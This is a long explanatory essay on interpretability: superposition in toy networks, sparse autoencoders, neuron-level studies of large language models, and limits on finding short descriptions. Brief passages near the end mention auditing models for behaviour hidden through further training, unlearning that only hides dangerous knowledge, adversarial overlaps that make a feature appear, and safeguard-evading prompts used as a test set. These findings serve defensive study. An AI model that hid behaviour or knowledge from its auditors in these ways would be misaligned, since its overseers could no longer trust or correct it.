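Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. Multiplying this sum by Wᵀ measures how far it points along each feature's direction. The vector b is a list of biases. In the training data, each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1.

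With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When all five were always present, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

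If the five directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, which gives 0.31, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, which gives −0.81. The table shows the results when features are present at full strength and every bias is −0.31.

| Features present | Totals for features 1 to 5, before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
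| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the ReLU alone would remove the two overlaps of −0.81. The bias reduces the two overlaps of 0.31 to zero but also weakens the true signal to 0.69. The output in the third row is wrong, since features 1 and 3 are present but a faint feature 2 appears.

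Packing works better than dropping features when such clashes are rare. A network that stores two features perfectly and drops three makes an error whenever a dropped feature is present. If each feature is present in one input out of ten, that happens in 27% of inputs, whereas two or more of the five features occur together in only 8%. If each is present in one input out of a hundred, the figures are 3% and 0.1%. The pentagon still weakens its signals, but as features become rarer, the error from clashes falls much faster than the error from leaving features out. Without the ReLU, even one feature causes errors in the others, and Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear version of the network never performs better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

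### Room for billions of directions

Five features fit into two dimensions only with large overlaps. In a space with many dimensions, a huge number of directions can be almost at right angles to one another, as a calculation with coin tosses shows.

Choose each direction by tossing a coin for every one of its m coordinates, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The overlap of two such directions, after scaling them to length 1, is the average of m products, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Such averages are usually close to zero. By a standard inequality, the chance that one lies more than ε from zero is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than

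N² × e^(−mε²/2)

If N is e^(mε²/4), this is less than 1, so some choice of coin tosses produces no bad pairs. The number of directions therefore grows exponentially with the dimension m, and doubling m squares the number. For 10,000 dimensions and overlaps of at most 0.1 (angles between 84 and 96 degrees), N is e²⁵, or about 72 billion.

A network with this many directions can't necessarily use them all at once. If 100 features are active and each overlaps by 0.1 with an absent one, their contributions could add up to 10. With random signs, the total would typically be about 1, but even that is as much as the absent feature would produce if it were present. A network can store this many features only if very few are active at a time or the overlaps are smaller.

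### From storing features to computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from old ones. The simplest example is the logical "and" of two features, which is 1 when both are present. A single neuron can compute it by adding the two inputs and subtracting 1, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging all the neurons that read both feature 1 and feature 2 shows whether both are present. Other features, such as 7 and 9, may also activate some of these neurons, but most of them do not read both 7 and 9, so the average stays close to zero unless 1 and 2 are both present. If the number of features present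 at once is fixed, the required number of neurons grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of input features, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. This growth rate describes very large networks, and Shi and colleagues point out that a logarithmic factor in the version with separate inputs is already about 25 billion for a million features.

Shared neurons can compute only a limited number of features. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider a network design whose parameters can be set to compute any list of "ands" in any order. A list of 1,000 can be ordered in 1,000! ways, which is about 2⁸⁵³⁰, and each order needs its own setting, so the parameters must hold at least about 8,530 bits. In general, F features need about F log F bits. Since n neurons in a few layers have roughly n² weights between them,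 they can compute at most about n²/log n features if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. Adler and Shavit prove that a similar limit applies when the network may make some mistakes, and they give a construction that comes close to it.

For 10,000 neurons the limit is about 7.5 million features, up to a constant factor, compared with the 72 billion directions available for storage. As Shi and colleagues explain, this limit applies to a design that must handle arbitrary lists of features. The construction of Hänni and colleagues can compute the "and" of every pair with so few neurons because it always computes the same list, and "every pair" is a very short description of half a million features. The counting argument from coin tosses and birthdays applies here too. Arbitrary features use up parameters, so a network can compute many more features than its parameters could specify one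 by one only if the features follow a pattern.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but it has been harder to show that training finds them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a trained network that seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with 50 neurons. But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the set-up had accidentally mixed a little of the other inputs into each correct answer. The network did well by reproducing this mixture, and its advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

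*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a repaired version that trains the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the usual square. Under squared error, the network computes half of the functions well and ignores the rest. The fourth power penalises large mistakes more heavily, and the network then computes all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that the network spreads each feature over five to seven neurons, so 10 to 12 features share each neuron. When the researchers copied one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the network's output matched the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, though only in a tiny network with an unusual loss.

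A feature may be readable from a network's neurons without affecting what the network does. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise "and" readable, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a network trained on "ands" ends up with a similar pattern of readouts when its first layer stays frozen at random values.

### From shared neurons to opacity

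The argument that distributed concepts make a network permanently opaque starts from the claim that no part of the network has a meaning of its own. Supposedly, this means that nobody can describe the network part by part, so no description shorter than the whole network will do.

The first claim is plausible only if the parts have to be neurons. In the pentagon network, each of the five directions has a meaning of its own, but neither of the two hidden neurons does, so neurons are a bad set of axes for this network. They are a natural choice where a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, since this makes their axes special. Elhage and colleagues note that other layers have no special axes, because one could rotate their activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, which would give completely different "neurons" without changing what the network computes.

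The last step also fails. The network trained on the fourth power of the error has 10,000 weights, and all of its neurons are shared. But a table of which neurons each feature uses (5,000 yes-or-no entries), plus three numbers, is enough to build a network whose error is only 1.13 times as large. At 32 bits per weight, this approximate description is about 60 times shorter than the weights. A hand-designed table works about as well as the learned one, so most of the table's details don't matter.

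Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks in superposition are noisily simulating larger ones, in which each feature would have its own neuron and most neurons would be inactive at any moment. If so, superposition is a form of compression, and the network is hard to read partly because someone would have to undo that compression. They based this suggestion on very small networks and said it was unclear what would carry over to real ones.

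A description of a layer in terms of its features could be much longer than the weights. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and represents a million features, of which 100 are active on a typical input. A dictionary giving the direction of each feature would contain 10 billion numbers, while the matrix of weights between two such layers has only 100 million. But a description of the layer's activity on one input would be short. Specifying which 100 features are active takes about 1,470 bits, and giving their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 1,600, whereas the 10,000 activations take up 160,000 bits at the same precision.

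Whether the longer description is an improvement depends on the observer and their purpose. It would be useless to someone who had to memorise it, but it would suit someone who wants to know why the network gave a certain output and can look up the features involved. For the second use, the total length matters less than whether each feature's entry is plain and easy to find. The argument from distribution rests on the mistaken assumption that an account in terms of parts has to be short.

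### When the features can be found

To use such a dictionary, an observer has to work out from a layer's activations which features are active and how strongly. There are more unknown strengths than activations, so infinitely many sets of strengths fit the activations. The theory of sparse recovery, or compressed sensing, shows that the observer can still find the right one if few features are active.

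A common method, basis pursuit, chooses the combination of features that would produce the observed activations with the smallest total strength, ignoring signs. Suppose the activations in the pentagon lie exactly at the corner for feature 2. They could come from feature 2 at strength 1, or from features 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. The totals are 1 and 3.24, so the method chooses feature 2 alone.

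As Shi and colleagues explain, if k out of d features are active and the directions are suitable (random ones usually are), this method recovers the strengths exactly when the number of dimensions is about

k × log(d/k)

up to a constant factor. For 100 active features out of a million, the formula gives about 920. Reading all the features with one fixed linear formula takes roughly k² log d dimensions, or about 138,000 in the same example, again ignoring constants. An observer who uses only linear formulas may therefore conclude that a feature is missing when a better method would recover it. Basis pursuit also runs in polynomial time, so a feasible observer can use it.

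Finding the directions in the first place is harder, but rarity helps here as well. If each feature is present one time in a hundred, about 98% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one. In a plot of the pentagon network's two hidden activations for thousands of these inputs, nearly all the points away from the centre would therefore lie on five straight lines. Someone who knew nothing about the network could count the features and see their directions. If every feature is present most of the time, the points form a cloud with no visible lines.

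Such a plot is impossible for a layer where 100 features are active on every input, so observers need more general methods. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues review proofs that such methods succeed under certain assumptions. They also review work by Cui and colleagues in which even the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Nobody knows whether the features of large language models meet such conditions, and in the worst case finding a sparse description is computationally hard, even when one exists.

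### Overlaps that no method can undo

Some combinations of features produce exactly the same activations, so no method can tell them apart. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same two activations as feature 2 at strength 0.62. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler case, with three features 120 degrees apart. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as when none of them is active.

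Even the unlimited observer cannot recover the features from the activations in these cases, because the information is lost. Later layers cannot recover it either, since they receive only the activations. If two inputs produce the same activations, those layers must treat them the same way. An observer who can see the original input has more information about it than those layers do. The overlap limits what the network can do with its features, but it does not hide any step of the computation from the observer.

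Overlap between features affects how accurate a description in terms of features can be. "The network detects feature 2" is wrong for an input with features 1 and 3, and a complete account would have to include such errors. Their effects can all be calculated from the weights, but they complicate the description and may matter a great deal to someone concerned about unusual inputs. If ten features each overlap by 0.1 with an eleventh, an attacker who activates all ten can make the eleventh appear fully present. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy network became more than three times as vulnerable to small deliberate changes in the input as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the link between superposition and this vulnerability holds in controlled examples, but that its importance in large networks is still unknown.

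### Several descriptions that fit equally well

The search for meaningful parts can also fail by finding too many answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They tried two common strategies. One is to look for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that gives the right outputs without the rest of the network, and then work out what each neuron in it does. They found many circuits that made no errors, and usually several consistent interpretations of each. The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. The test is to replace those neurons' activations with their values from a different input and check that the output changes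 as it would if one replaced the same step in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms, and each passed perfectly in more than one place in the network.

The network with nine numbers from the first section allows a mild version of this. One account is that A counts the ones. Another is that A detects whether there is at least one 1, and the output is yes when A is active and B is not. If any output above 0 means yes, both accounts give the right answer for all four inputs, and they still do when we replace A's or B's activation with its activation from another input. The accounts are compatible, since "at least one" is a coarser reading of the count. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found conflict more seriously, because they have different intermediate steps or put the same steps in different places.

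Several explanations may fit because the observer has not tested enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Many methods for interpreting networks also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An observer can rule out some explanations by comparing the results with those from a random network and others by testing them on new inputs, and a more capable observer would do both better.

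In other cases the network does contain several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour by itself. Researchers sometimes disable a part that seemed essential and find that another part compensates. Descriptions of two different circuits can then both be correct, but a full explanation would include both. More targeted experiments could show what each contributes.

The hardest case is one in which two descriptions of a network agree on every input and every intervention that the chosen standard allows. An unlimited observer could confirm the agreement but could not choose between the descriptions, because the standard counts no other facts as relevant. If no further fact makes one description the network's own, then there is no single true algorithm to find. Both descriptions are exact, and nothing about the network remains unknown.

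Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations must be unique. One response is to adopt a stricter standard, such as preferring the simplest description or requiring several kinds of evidence. This may single out one explanation, but which one depends partly on the observer's choice of standard. Another response, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours, is to accept any explanation that lets an observer predict and control the network. If two such explanations made different predictions about an untested input, the choice between them would still matter, but running the network on that input would settle it.

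There can be a fact about roughly how a network works even if the details are ambiguous. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks use the same method without specifying what the method is. The test creates variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then checks whether one network's activations resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. Sun and Toneva tried the test on 600 small networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four groups of networks used different ways of sorting the list, and two used counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting groups and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva knew in advance which method each network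 used, which is rarely possible with a trained network, but the result suggests that there can be a definite answer to whether a network sorts or counts even when there are several answers to which neurons do the sorting.

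## Features, neurons and the unexplained remainder in large models

Nobody knows in advance what methods a large language model uses, so researchers start from its activations and work out what they mean. For several years, much of the field assumed that individual neurons were too tangled to study, and trained sparse autoencoders to find features instead. In late 2026, several groups studied individual neurons again and found them much easier to interpret than expected, which started a dispute about how tangled large networks are.

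### What sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder gives every feature in its dictionary a strength and uses these strengths to rebuild a layer's activations, x. If f is the list of strengths and D is the matrix of directions, a common form of training minimises

|x − Df|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises long lists of active features. The two penalties conflict even when only one feature is present. If its strength is s and its direction has length 1, the loss from recording it at strength f is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is recorded at 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.05 is recorded at 0. Other designs avoid this shrinkage, but any cap on the number of active features can leave some out.

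To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may make the predictions even worse.

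Bushnaq suspects that many people missed the problem because papers reported these scores on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is much worse, because a model needs far more training to get from 2.0 to 1.5 than from 5.0 to 4.5. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed in a reply but pointed out that converting loss into computing power is difficult.

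Larger dictionaries did not remove the error. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in 2024 that large autoencoders have high error on mostly the same passages of text as small ones. A linear function of the original activations could also predict about half of the error, so it was not just random noise. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that harmful-request detectors based on dictionary features did worse on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear classifier trained on the activations. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders are also among the methods that can give plausible results on random networks.

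These results make it hard to tell whether the reconstruction error comes from the networks or the method. If some of a layer's activity does not consist of sparse features, no dictionary of this kind will capture it. If the features exist but training fails to find them, a better method might. Studying neurons avoids reconstruction error, because a list of their activations is exact and requires no second network, but the list is useful only if people can tell what the neurons do.

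### A legible version of an old image classifier

Much of the early case against treating neurons as units of interpretation came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the field's standard test subject. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata, who had helped make that case, trained new versions of the same size on the same data, with architectural changes that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He attributes the unclear neurons in the original to architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools that made those layers look even less coherent.

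He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. Under the theory of superposition, networks combine unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, so the small versions should have done this the most, but they did not.

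Cammarata has also reinterpreted the classic examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

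The retrained networks show that a classifier of this size can do the task without a tangled last layer. They are weaker evidence about the original network, which has different weights, so Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find as they developed. These neurons grew to cover neighbouring concepts, and he saw no sign that the network was packing unrelated concepts together.

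These are mostly one researcher's judgements, in an essay he calls informal and a working hypothesis. Someone who compares enough pictures of cats and cars will probably find some shape they share, so the V shape could be a coincidence. If the neuron does respond to that shape, a plain V should activate it, and cats and cars with the shape hidden should not.

Results for one architecture may also not carry over to another. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an older image classifier. Explanations based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, were more complete and easier to understand. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that older designs produced messier layers, but an observer cannot assume that neurons are the right parts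 to study.

### What a neuron in a language model contributes

For every token it reads, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds something to it. The neurons at issue are in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. In many recent models, such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the list, a gate g and a second value u. Its activation is

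a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g ÷ (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u is −2, it is about −5.7. If g = −3 and u = 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3. The neuron then multiplies its activation a by w, a fixed list of numbers for that neuron, and adds the result to the residual stream. It can therefore push the stream strongly along w or in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's *poles* and looks for a meaning in each.

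In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Older results were very different, though they used different models, tools and standards. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. That same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

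Cammarata attributes most of the remaining neurons with seemingly unrelated jobs to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron takes on new jobs related to its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs had been combined at random.

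The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One of Cammarata's examples is a Titanic neuron that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and the steam engines of the period. It also seemed to have some unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise.

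Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a text about cracking passwords and in another about the Gospels. In both, it makes "John" a more likely next word, referring to the program John the Ripper in the first text and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if judged only by the texts that activate it, and an automated description of when it is active does not mention John.

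Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The share of neurons that contribute more than one concept overall could be higher, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and a different concept in another. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. An observer can therefore use much the same dictionary for the whole model.

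Facts, however, do seem to be distributed. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so an observer could still see their connection to it. Distribution in this case makes an explanation longer but doesn't make its parts meaningless, and the argument that distributed concepts cause permanent opacity requires meaningless parts.

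### How many neurons matter at once

An explanation of one output would be shorter if it could leave out most neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits through a model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model can do without.

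Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9%.

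Converted into computing power, as in Bushnaq's comparison, this 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to training with a little over 40% less computation. This assumes that ten times as much training computation lowers a model's loss by 11%, a rough rule from early studies of how models scale. The reduction matters, but it is far smaller than the factor of ten or a hundred that Bushnaq estimated for one autoencoder at one layer. The comparison favors the neurons, however, because the experiment left other parts of the model intact, including a shared expert that processes every token.

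To work out what individual neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate each one and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" with similar causes and effects. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described them in ordinary language. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. Deleting a neuron damages the model's predictions, and for strong activations, substituting these guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote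 text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This last result is particularly good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives a neuron, because a description that only fitted the examples already seen would be unlikely to produce stronger ones.

The 95% accuracy is less impressive for finding rare events. Suppose that a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and that predictions are right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. In a million passages, the description would pick out 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron, but also 49,950 that do not, so fewer than one in fifty of its selections would be correct. Random text is also an easy test, because for a neuron that responds to Colorado, a passage about Colorado is easier to tell apart from a random passage than from one about Utah.

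Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Stronger activations are also easier to describe, so the descriptions are weakest for weaker activations, which an average score gives observers the least reason to examine.

### Smaller shares and larger numbers

All the sparsity figures in that study come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit.

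In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
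|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons kept is the better measure of how sparse a network is, but the number kept determines how much an observer has to read. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to go through the 286,000 neurons for a single token. Listing which of the model's roughly 1.3 million neurons to keep takes about a million bits, unless the choice follows a pattern. A computer could store that list easily, and it is tiny compared with the 432 billion bits that the model's weights take up at 16 bits each.

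The choice of model may also have made the neurons look cleaner. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seemed selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because its router depends much less on which token it is handling, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

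Even for that model, the figure of "92.2% removed" depends partly on which neurons Tigges and colleagues counted. Their rule keeps 7.8% of the active neurons in the chosen experts, but about 18% of all active neurons if the shared expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss. These differences do not overturn the finding of sparsity.

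### Which text the researchers choose

The same small rise in average loss can come from every prediction getting slightly worse or from a large failure on unusual text. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and rises by 2.9%, or 0.058. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token only about 1/330 of its previous probability.

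testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related complaint about the neuron studies. People want to interpret language models partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so success on familiar text is a weak test. The post suggests several harder kinds of text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
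- random strings of words
- rare tokens that are known to provoke strange behaviour
- documents that receive special emphasis in training, such as system prompts
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

The post also proposes a sensible minimum standard: an explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. "This neuron responds to Colorado" could be accurate and still fail that standard when the prompt is about Colorado. The Titanic neuron does better if its activity shows that the model is predicting "boat" before the word appears.

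Shone and Dunlap report practical tests of this sort in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

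They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. This is a useful answer to a specific question, though it is far from explaining the whole model. The weaker results on harmful text suggest that some information is easier to read from many activations together than from one or a few neurons at a time.

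### How researchers received the claims

Cammarata, Tigges and their colleagues, who make the strongest claims, have a financial interest in them because they work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire has not always favoured neurons. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an interface, since retired, that was built on the rival method.

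The independent evidence is therefore valuable. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons can be sparse, and Shone and Dunlap did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. But neither study tests the claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, though inneratom-ai plans to test it.

*Media Monitor* reports that MIT Technology Review found experts divided over the significance of the claims. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

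Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the poles for which an observer can name a main job. Hilton's figure covers how the whole model works, including how those jobs combine to produce an answer. An observer who can name a main job for 90% of the poles may still be unable to explain how the model reaches an answer. Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

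### Training a network to have fewer connections

The neuron studies are attempts to interpret networks that nobody designed to be legible. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes OpenAI's attempt to train more legible ones. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In 2025 OpenAI trained language models similar to its old GPT-2, but with many more neurons and only a few dozen connections for each.

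An observer can trace an activation back to its causes more easily when each neuron has fewer incoming connections. If every neuron has 3,000, there are 9 million paths to it from two steps earlier and 27 billion from three. With 30 connections, the counts are 900 and 27,000 respectively. Many of these paths may not matter for a particular output, but the observer has to find out which ones do.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that, for simple behaviours, the trained models contained small circuits that people could understand and that could perform the behaviour on their own. This is stronger evidence than a set of plausible labels, because an explanation of a sufficient circuit leaves out nothing that the behaviour needs.

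Training that removes most of a network's connections also makes the network less capable, so a sparse model has to be larger to match a dense one. Wolfram's engineered grids had a similar drawback. The sparse-model result shows that the number of connections an observer must follow depends on how engineers train a network as well as on the task. It does not explain any existing dense model, because the sparse model is a different network and may do the same task differently.

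### From legible parts to a legible whole

The last layer of InceptionV1 now seems to be unreadable because of that model's particular architecture, since changing the architecture largely removed the problem. Some other confusing results, such as the apparently unrelated functions of the "John" and Titanic neurons, were artifacts of the tools used to study them. Some of what sparse autoencoders leave out may also be an artifact of the method, although nobody has shown that all of it is.

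Neither explanation fits the spread of facts over many neurons as well, because the spread remains when observers use better tools. Something similar may be true of the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model near its full capacity to compress features in the stream with overlapping directions, even if it does not do so in its MLP neurons. She argues that compression is needed more in the stream and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, an observer who wants to know how one readable neuron affects another has to account for the overlaps in the stream that connects them.

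The unexplained neurons could also be important. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 2.7 million poles. If Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B also held for that model, about 53,000 to 106,000 of them would not yet be understood. An observer who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour would have to check these poles, even though they might do nothing of interest.

Even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining an output would require knowing how the labelled contributions combine. This is easy in some networks. In the coin-toss network, for example, one hidden unit detects the input and the output unit produces the stored answer. Language models are more like Søgaard's film review with thousands of favourable and unfavourable words, where each word has an obvious effect but a reader cannot keep track of them all. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token are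 even harder to follow, because their contributions do not simply add up. A neuron in one layer can open or close the gate of a neuron in the next, so its effect depends on the activity of many others.

With 286,000 neurons there are about 41 billion pairs, and some computations may depend on larger groups. An observer does not need to examine every combination if the combinations follow a rule shorter than the list of contributions. Researchers have found such rules for simple behaviours in small or specially trained networks, but not for most of what a large language model does. Being able to interpret the model's neurons does not guarantee that such rules exist.

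## Short descriptions that exist but cannot be found

Even if the contributions of a language model's neurons combine by some short rule, an observer still has to find that rule. The search is a computation that may take far too long or never reach a definite end. Some limits on this search apply even to the unlimited observer, and others apply only to feasible observers.

### Why no program can compute description length

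Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K(x), the description length of any string x. A second program could then run it on each string in turn, from the shortest up, and print the first one whose K is more than 1,000,000.

If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, the second program has 11,000. Its search must succeed, because there are more strings than programs of a million bits or fewer. A program of 11,000 bits would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. A longer first program cannot exist either, because the programmer can replace a million with a much larger number by adding only a few bits to the second program.

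The same proof works for networks. If a program could compute K(f) for the function f of any network, a short search program could use it to find and print a network whose function has no short description. But the search program plus instructions for running that network would be a short description of the function, so no program can compute K(f) for every network.

An unlimited observer can find upper limits on K(x) by running all the programs shorter than x side by side. Any program that prints x is a shorter description than x itself. But some shorter programs will still be running, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will stop, so the observer may have the shortest description without knowing it.

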